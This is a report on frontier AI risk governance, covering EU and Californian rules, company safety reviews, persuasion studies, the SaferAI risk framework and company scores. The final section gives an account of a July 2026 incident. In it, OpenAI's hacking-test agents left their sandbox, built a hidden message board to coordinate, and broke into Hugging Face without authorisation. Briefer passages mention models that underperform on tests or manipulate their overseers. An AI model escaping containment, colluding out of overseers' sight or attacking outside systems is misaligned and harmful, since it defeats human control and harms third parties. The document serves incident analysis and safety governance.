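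The strictest requirements still depend on release. A developer has to complete the full assessment before placing a model on the market, and give the AI Office a report by the time it does so. If a company uses a model for a year to write its own software and never sells it, the chapter sets no date for a full assessment or a separate report on that model. The AI Office might still learn of the model, because the report on a later product would have to describe the company's plans for using other AI models to develop that product further.

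The code also can't extend the Act, because following the code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act. Hardwareluxx explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubt that the Act covers incidents during internal tests. A Commission official, however, argued in the Euronews report that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. That argument might justify investigating a breakout, but it would be a poor basis for preventing one, because the duty to assess the model would arise only after it escaped.

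OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but that does not settle whether it had a duty to. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the hack with its usual safeguards off. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, Sol's role could trigger the duty, since the chapter's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. The duty would be harder to establish if an unreleased model had acted alone. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

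California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. Developers of frontier models must publish how they manage risk, report safety incidents and send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries can cover models that never reach customers. But SB 53 is mainly a transparency law and its assessments concern catastrophes, so it has no equivalent of the European code's search for harm to mental health or fundamental rights.

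## Separate responsible-AI and frontier-safety reviews inside companies

The European code puts manipulation on the same short list as weapons and cyberattacks, but different people inside a company may handle these risks. A responsible-AI review checks a product for problems such as bias, privacy loss, unsafe content and harm to users. A frontier-safety review checks whether a model has reached a capability threshold for severe harm. Either review could cover persuasion, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have treated it differently.

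### Google DeepMind's two councils

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart et al., 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested its early Gemini models. Two internal councils guided the work. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior experts, reviewed it on ethical and safety grounds, while the AGI Safety Council concentrated on extreme risks. Both could ask for new research. For example, reviews of early image-and-text models showed that the company needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias, so researchers developed some.

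Staff ran two sets of tests for ordinary harms such as hate speech, harassment and threats to child safety. Development evaluations gave the people training a model regular feedback. Assurance evaluations came before the decision on public release and used prompts that the training team could not see, because a good score on prompts the team had seen might have shown only that the team had tuned the model to them.

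Google's separate policy for severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. It leaves other risks to Google's wider responsibility practices, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* did in 2024. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, staff test how close it is to each threshold. If it has reached a critical threshold, they must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

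This function can therefore hold back a release, but Google does not name it in the framework. It could be the AGI Safety Council, another committee or a single executive. The function can also let a few trusted testers use a model before the full assessment. The framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a problem, but does not explain how a finding from a responsible-AI review would reach the people judging severe risks.

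OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is clearer about who decides. A group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and recommends steps such as further tests or stronger safeguards. The group can recommend a delay but can't impose one, because OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI's system cards also report ordinary safety tests and Preparedness tests in separate parts.

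| Review | Subjects | Main evidence | Who can hold back a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, ordinary harms (2024) | Child safety, hate speech, accuracy, fairness, harassment | Development and assurance evaluations | Unclear; the council reviews and steers the work |
| Google DeepMind, severe risks (2026) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Capability tests, assessment of safeguards, safety case | An unnamed "governance function" |
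| OpenAI, severe risks (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |

### How OpenAI moved persuasion

Persuasion used to be a category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the original threshold for its "Critical" level, which a model would reach if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the category in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* and said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (written rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

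OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe risks. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Severity and immediacy are probably the hardest criteria for persuasion to meet, since beliefs tend to change gradually and people can sometimes correct them.

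Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the capability. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the research categories that the same update created for possible severe risks that did not yet meet the criteria. It used those categories for nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform on tests.

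Manipulation later reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. The framework lists manipulation with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets three tiers of capability for each of those three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

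The European code requires measurable tiers for all four named risks, so the tiers missing from OpenAI's published document may be a problem unless the full version of its European framework contains them. OpenAI describes the published document as a summary of that framework.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a representative who said the company had developed new tests for this capability, some involving human participants.

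Google DeepMind (2026) later described such an experiment. Researchers randomly assigned people to a group without AI or to one of two groups in which an AI model steered them, explicitly in one and less explicitly in the other. They measured attitudes before and after, and looked at behavior as well as beliefs. They also studied how likely a model is to manipulate people, which matters when nobody has asked it to.

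Version 3.1 of Google's framework keeps the manipulation threshold but labels it exploratory. Google reasons that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself, so the risk doesn't justify very expensive security for the model's weights. The slow pace of harm may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to exclude persuasion, but Google treats it only as a reason to limit spending on safeguards.

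The threshold is hard for outsiders to apply because Google doesn't put a number on "substantially" or list the high-stakes situations. Google has set lower thresholds, for significant but not severe harm, only for weapons and for AI research and misalignment. A model that could do moderate harm through manipulation would therefore fall under Google's ordinary reviews. If a model manipulated the employees overseeing it, the misalignment rules might apply, since they cover models that can get around basic oversight.

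### How persuasive current models are

In the 2026 preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

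| Human persuaders | Change they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they were paid for about eight hours of research and then competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included four world champions, and they chose the topics. They lost to the AI, and still lost after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place.

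Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing when their partner was making things up.

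In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain than the ratio Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize when they describe AI as more than three times as effective. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

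Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people would give an unknown campaigner 14 minutes.

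These results partly support both companies. A developer can measure persuasion before release, which weakens OpenAI's argument for relying on monitoring. But the harm depends heavily on how many people a campaign reaches and when, which a test before release can't establish. Because the effect fades, one conversation is less likely to change public opinion lastingly, but it could still affect a vote the next day.

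The speed result also suggests that a company could, as a safeguard, limit the length and pace of political messages from accounts that contact many people. A frontier-safety team might measure the danger, but the product team would control the limit and would also have to consider users who want long answers for good reasons. The limit would reduce the effect of each conversation, but a slower model could still hold thousands of them at once.

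### Testing at three levels

In a 2023 paper, Weidinger and others proposed testing AI at the levels of capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues applied the same thinking in a 2024 report. They argue that testing a model in isolation can't show, for instance, whether a false answer would mislead the reader. That may depend on who the reader is and what they are using the model for.

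Persuasion shows what each level adds:

| Level | What to find out | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | How many claims the model can make, and how accurate they are | About 37 checkable claims per conversation, with accuracy varying widely between models |
| Human interaction | Whether a conversation changes what people believe or do | A 12.9-point change that mostly fades within months |
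| Systemic impact | Whether AI changes elections, fundraising or public trust | Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure this |

A company can't do all this before release. Weidinger and colleagues write that people understand a technology's effects best after it is in wide use, when it is harder to change. They recommend testing at several points, starting during training, and suggest that outsiders could do some of the work if they are better placed.

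Weidinger and colleagues' main lesson from joining safety and responsibility evaluation was that the two fields have much in common. Similar methods, tools and institutions work for evaluating both bias and bioweapons risks. Collaboration also helped researchers clarify what they were trying to measure. The teams paid particular attention to medicine, jobs and current affairs because records from earlier models showed that users would ask about them.

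The report is a company's account of its own work and doesn't compare it with a company that kept the fields separate. The company also kept a specialised council for extreme risks, so the report supports sharing methods and evidence more than it supports having a single committee.

### The case for separate reviews

An expert who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen may know little about discrimination in hiring. Some evidence is also secret, so a large combined team might not be allowed to see all of it. OpenAI points out, for example, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

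Separate reviews also keep routine problems from crowding out severe risks, which can happen when both are ranked in a single risk register. A team with its own testers and the power to delay a launch would not have to choose between addressing one and addressing the other. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high threshold for severe harm, which is meant to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size.

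But a high threshold leaves some serious harms uncovered. Suppose fraudsters use a chatbot to cheat ten million people out of $500 each. The total loss of $5 billion is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions losses above $1 billion, but from a single incident, and these are ten million separate frauds. A responsible-AI review could test whether the model refuses to write a fraudulent message, but the harm from any one message looks small. OpenAI's investigators might notice the pattern after release, but by then many people would already have lost money.

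Separate teams can also miss each other's evidence. In the GPT-4o update, users' ratings probably taught the model to please people, which is relevant to testing for manipulation. Conversely, the finding that people can't spot false claims in a rapid stream of text is relevant to testing for factual inaccuracy, which Google DeepMind treats as an ordinary harm. Teams that don't talk may also duplicate work, since both need adversarial testers and ethical approval for experiments on people.

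A reasonable compromise is to keep specialist teams, let each delay a release, and require each to read the other's results first. Someone must also be responsible for risks that neither team claims. This would slow some launches, and it would fail if the teams treated reading each other's results as a formality.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models had attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. The report raised doubts about who had an overview of severe risks at OpenAI.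 OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. ETV Bharat received the same statement and reported it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. At the time, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

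Both sides accept that OpenAI divides the work by subject. They disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists, but that matters less than whether someone compares the results across subjects. Suppose an agent is moderately good at both hacking and AI research. The specialist reviewing each skill might find it acceptable, but the two skills together could let the agent tamper with the training of its successor. The head of safety could catch this, and so could the Safety Advisory Group if it still reviews all the reports, as the 2025 framework requires. But someone would first have to test the combination.

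The head of safety's independence is also unclear. A month before the dispute, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety teams. The European code bars the executive who monitors risk at a large company from also running research. OpenAI could comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else, but its public framework doesn't name the person who holds it.

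## A combined risk framework and how companies score against it

A list of what a complete safety framework should contain makes it easier to spot gaps in a company's own, such as the failure to name a risk monitor. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, provides such a list. It combines AI companies' capability thresholds with methods from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A later SaferAI study used the list to score twelve companies.

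The framework has four parts. A developer first identifies risks, then decides how much risk to accept and turns that decision into measurable limits. It applies safeguards to keep risk within those limits, and it sets up governance to determine who makes each decision and who checks it.

The developer identifies risks through published research and open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. For example, a developer might have tested only what its model learned about pathogens during training. Red-teamers could point out that a model able to read very long documents can also pick up dangerous knowledge from whatever a user gives it. The developer would then have to revise its account of how the harm could happen.

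### From a tolerated risk to a required safeguard

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a developer or society will accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as a probability and a severity over a period, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and give its probability.

They argue that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do, and that companies should publish their own until then. However, the risks add up across companies. If ten companies each accept a 0.5% annual chance of a catastrophe, society faces an annual chance of almost 5%.

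The developer then chooses pairs of indicators. Each pair has a risk indicator, such as a benchmark score, that measures how dangerous the model is, and a control indicator that measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching threshold. If it can't, the developer must pause development.

Suppose a company accepts at most a 0.5% chance a year that its model enables a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Analysts think that 20 criminal groups would try such an attack each year. Experts estimate how much the model would add to each group's chance of success at different scores on a hacking benchmark. (All these numbers are invented.)

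| Benchmark score | Added chance of success per group | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of groups that safeguards may let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.02% | 0.4% | All |
| 60% | 0.1% | About 2% | 25% |
| 80% | 0.5% | About 10% | 5% |

The last column is the tolerated risk divided by the risk without safeguards. A model that scores 40% needs no special protection, but the company sets its trigger there because the risk passes 0.5% at slightly higher scores. Before the company can use a model that scores 60%, its safeguards have to stop three out of four groups.

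A group can get around the safeguards by stealing the model or by tricking it into helping. If 5% of groups could steal the model, about 21% could trick it and the company would still meet the 25% limit. At a score of 80%, theft alone would use up the whole 25%, so the company would have to improve its security before better refusal training could make the model acceptable.

The company also has to show that it meets the limit. To be 95% confident that fewer than 21% of skilled groups can trick the model, it would need 13 independent test teams to try and all fail. For a limit of 5%, it would need 59 teams.

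Campos and colleagues also want developers to keep monitoring conditions outside the company, such as criminals' use of AI. If the number of groups doubled to 40, the 25% limit would fall to 12.5% even if the model stayed the same.

The experts' estimates are the weakest numbers. If a model that scores 60% added 0.4% to each group's chance instead of the estimated 0.1%, a company that met the 25% limit would be taking about four times the risk it had agreed to accept. Campos and colleagues give a similar fictional example, pairing a 60% Cybench score with a specific level of security, and concede that current methods can't rigorously establish such links.

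They recommend doing most of this work before the final training run. Developers can often predict roughly how a larger model will score, and security improvements take a long time. A team that starts just before release will also be under commercial pressure to conclude that its existing safeguards are good enough.

### Who decides and who checks

Under the governance part of the framework, each risk has an owner, a senior manager who makes decisions about it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but doesn't make those decisions. A board committee oversees senior management, and internal auditors report to the board so the managers they check can't easily silence them. Outside auditors add expertise that the company may lack. These roles would fill several of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found with STECA, where companies named nobody to do an important task.

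The controls in the framework mostly concern the model's security, its resistance to misuse and evidence that it won't cause harm by itself. But the same logic applies to the coding agent with write access. The risk indicator could be the agent's ability to write hidden backdoors, and the control indicator could be the share of planted backdoors that get past reviewers when they are busy.

### The Shanghai framework

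Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published version 1.0 of another combined framework in July 2025. It analyses each risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables the harm. The coding agent might be harmless in a closed test environment but dangerous with write access to a bank's software, even though its abilities are the same. The source of the threat could be a criminal, a careless engineer or the agent itself.

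The framework also sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which the risk is intolerable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports on tests of models in seven risk areas. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, so the laboratory judged those risks manageable "under current deployment conditions". The tested models predate the ones that reached the top of many cyber benchmarks in 2026.

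The laboratory's next report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), is version 1.5 but cites version 1.0 of the framework. It updates the tests in five risk areas and adds 17 harder cyberattack scenarios. It also tests defences, including a method that pits attackers against defenders to find and patch software flaws automatically.

The Shanghai framework focuses more on the environment a model operates in, while Campos and colleagues focus more on how much risk is acceptable. The two work well together because a change of environment can alter the number of attackers or the amount of damage in a risk calculation. But a yellow line based on a benchmark has the same weakness as any other capability threshold unless someone checks that the assumed environment matches the real one.

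That is especially difficult for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. The developer can't control where the model runs or withdraw it if conditions change. Concordia AI has since worked with the Chinese developer Z.AI on a framework for such models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

### Scores for twelve companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) turns the SaferAI framework into 65 criteria and applies them to twelve companies' published policies. Companies score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria have different weights, but each of the four areas counts for a quarter of the total.

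Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI just behind at 33%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Best practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
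| Safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Companies could improve most quickly in governance, where they could copy each other because at least one company already does most things fairly well. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI has a board committee that can reverse management's decisions, and Anthropic has an executive responsible for its safety policy. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Copying would help less with risk analysis, because some of the methods may not exist yet.

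Two of the lowest results matter particularly for system-level analysis. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score was 6% for assurance processes, which are meant to provide evidence that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm of its own accord. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

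The combined score of 54% shows that much stronger commitments are possible on paper, but it probably overstates what one company could achieve. It takes the highest of twelve judgements on each criterion, so any overly generous score raises it. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues considered leaders in AI capability. A company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on it.

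### OpenAI's score on risk tolerance

OpenAI came first in risk analysis and evaluation but scored only 16% for setting a risk tolerance. Its Preparedness Framework specifies how many casualties or how much damage would count as severe, but not what chance of such harm OpenAI would accept. An annual chance of either one in a thousand or one in a million would be consistent with the document.

The score has two parts. The definition of the tolerance counts for 80% and the process for setting it for 20%. OpenAI received 50% for describing the tolerance in words, 10% for attaching probabilities and 0% for a fully numerical version, which average 20%. It received nothing for consulting the public or regulators about the tolerance, or for explaining departures from other industries' norms:

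0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%

Meta scored highest on this part, at 22%. It named specific outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, but gave no probabilities either. A reader of any of the twelve documents would therefore struggle to tell whether the company had exceeded the risk it considers acceptable.

### Changes since the scoring

The scores apply to earlier versions of the companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind's framework has also changed since then.

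The published weights give a rough idea of how much losing the pause would affect Anthropic's score. The pause criterion accounts for 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had scored 50% on it. If that fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's overall score would drop by about 1.6 points, just enough to put it behind OpenAI. Many people would give the pause far more weight than 3.25%. The actual change in score could be larger or smaller, because version 3 rewrote much of the policy.

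Some companies weakened their commitments during the study. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said what it "would" do, but in the August version it often said "may" instead. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three councils that could review risks, and version 3.0 replaced them with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes may reflect learning, but outsiders can't tell whether they do unless the company publishes an explanation.

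### Safety culture

The governance part of the SaferAI framework also covers safety culture. The idea became prominent after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's nuclear agency, used the term in its report on the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. In 1991, the group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety the attention its importance deserves.

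The group first put most of the blame on the operators, who had disabled safety systems during a test. In 1992, it gave more weight to the reactor's design and to failures throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Engineers at another plant had discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The designers knew about this but had not fixed it at Chernobyl, and the operators did not understand the danger.

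Campos and colleagues explain that information can get lost inside a company because managers have an incentive to pass good news upwards and hold back bad news. If each of four levels of management passes on 70% of the bad news it receives, the chief executive hears only 24% of it, even if nobody intends to hide a danger. Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and leaders who visibly welcome bad news help.

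Other industries try to measure culture, although each measure can mislead:

| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff surveys | Hospitals ask whether staff feel free to question a superior's decision | Staff may give the answers they think managers want |
| Reporting rates | NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American aviation since 1976 | More reports can mean more danger or more trust |
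| Response times | A plant records how long known faults go unrepaired | Staff may close a case without fixing the fault |
| Independent authority | A company counts how often safety officials stop work and how often managers overrule them | An unused veto can mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody dared to use it |

Choosing the wrong safety measure can hide a serious risk. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as evidence that its refineries were safe. But that rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls and is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judged the danger of sabotage by how rarely its chatbot gives rude answers.

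### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme shows what a strong safety culture can look like when formal authority supports it. In April 1963, the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard had found possible defects in about 14% of the joints it tested, but had not gone on to test all the others.

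The Navy set up SUBSAFE that year solely to keep the hull watertight and make sure that a flooded submarine can recover. Staff need recorded evidence, such as a test result, that every critical part meets the standard. Independent engineers, rather than the manager responsible for cost and schedule, have the authority to waive technical requirements, and a separate safety office audits the work. Annual training includes the story of *Thresher*.

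Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion*, in 1968, and that submarine did not have SUBSAFE certification. Most of the submarines lost earlier were much cruder, so the full comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect. But the Navy lost three between 1946 and 1963, about one every six years. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more since 1963.

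Better technology and training probably explain some of the improvement, but the record is still strong evidence that SUBSAFE works for the hazard it covers. SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent navigation errors like the one in 2005, when the submarine *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain and one sailor was killed. The submarine was still able to surface and return to port.

AI companies could copy the separation of powers more easily than the technical standards. A company could bar the executive responsible for a launch date from waiving a safety test. It would be harder to specify what evidence shows that a model is safe, because nobody has the equivalent of a pressure test for a model's intentions.

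### Public evidence on culture at AI companies

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score for culture, 63%. Its policy lets staff report violations anonymously, protects them from retaliation and promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. xAI scored 58%, OpenAI 20%, Google DeepMind 12% and Meta 3%. NVIDIA did best on building risk awareness into daily work, partly because it commits to regular safety drills.

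These scores cover promises and procedures. They don't show how many people use the reporting channels, how quickly managers respond or whether staff trust the protections. Critics have made allegations about OpenAI's culture since the Hugging Face hack, but an outsider can't easily tell how typical any incident is. Companies could publish the results of anonymous surveys, the number of concerns staff raise and the time taken to resolve them, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

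Culture also counts for only 2.5% of the overall score. This low weight may be sensible for a study of documents, which are poor evidence of culture, but it means that a high overall score is very weak evidence that staff would act on a warning.

### What a score can't measure

The main objection to the scoring method is that a company can raise its score by changing only what it publishes. If OpenAI published a precise numerical tolerance for every risk and received full marks for it, its overall score would rise by about 5.6 points, from 33% to 39%. Separate criteria cover whether the safeguards would keep risk below the tolerance, which limits but doesn't remove the reward for publishing a tolerance without acting on it.

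xAI is an example of the gap between documents and conduct. It had committed to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Its draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published a month after the model, left those thresholds out.

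A careful company may also score too low because it writes little down. Other ratings that consider research and published test results rank some companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%.

Another reason for caution is that SaferAI wrote both the framework and the scoring criteria, so a high score partly measures agreement with SaferAI. It also helped G42 write its policy, which ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

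The best defence of the method is that outsiders have little else to go on. They can't check a commitment that a company never wrote down, and a vague one is almost as hard to check. Written commitments also have legal weight in California, where SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to promise less, and a public score is one of the few pressures on them to promise more.

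An auditor with access to a company could sample its commitments and look for evidence that staff had kept them. For the promise to pause, that might mean checking whether a safety official had ever delayed a launch and what happened next. But records can be false. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel for the Navy's submarine hulls, and the paperwork looked fine until a colleague noticed altered records. An auditor of an AI company would therefore need to repeat some tests as well as read the reports.

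## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is better evidence of how a company responds to warnings than any published policy, because several warnings preceded a serious incident and OpenAI later published their dates. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack that nobody had authorised.

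### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified software flaw to retrieve hidden text. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

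The agents left this isolated environment through flaws in a shared internal service that supplied their software packages. At Hugging Face, they ran commands on 41 servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests.

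Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, with its safeguards reduced.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's report gives enough dates to reconstruct what the company noticed and how it responded:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
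| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | During training, agents left messages for one another on the shared service and reached the internet | An internal team noticed message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, saw that they were using the service as a message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
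| 5 July | The service had broken down under the agents' traffic | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and revoked their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws it knew about | It resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July | None reported |
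| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials among the agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack | OpenAI linked the two events and told Hugging Face |

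OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, and it also notified the European AI Office.

When responders dealt with the compromised service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not understand that the agents had built a message board, or why the agents' communication mattered. Another team at OpenAI had noticed messages in late May, and the responders of 27 June had identified the message board, but this information had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

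One reason may be that the problem didn't fit neatly within either security engineering or alignment research. Security engineers saw the events of 5 July as a vulnerable service and repaired it. Agents that secretly cooperate to get around restrictions would have alarmed an alignment researcher even if they had done no damage. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

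OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how serious this failure was. The technical report says that, with hindsight, early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have" and lists weak escalation among the causes.

### The outside investigation

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents that joined were a minority of the tens of thousands in the tests, but they included more than 90% of the 533 that were already active on the board before the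 attack.

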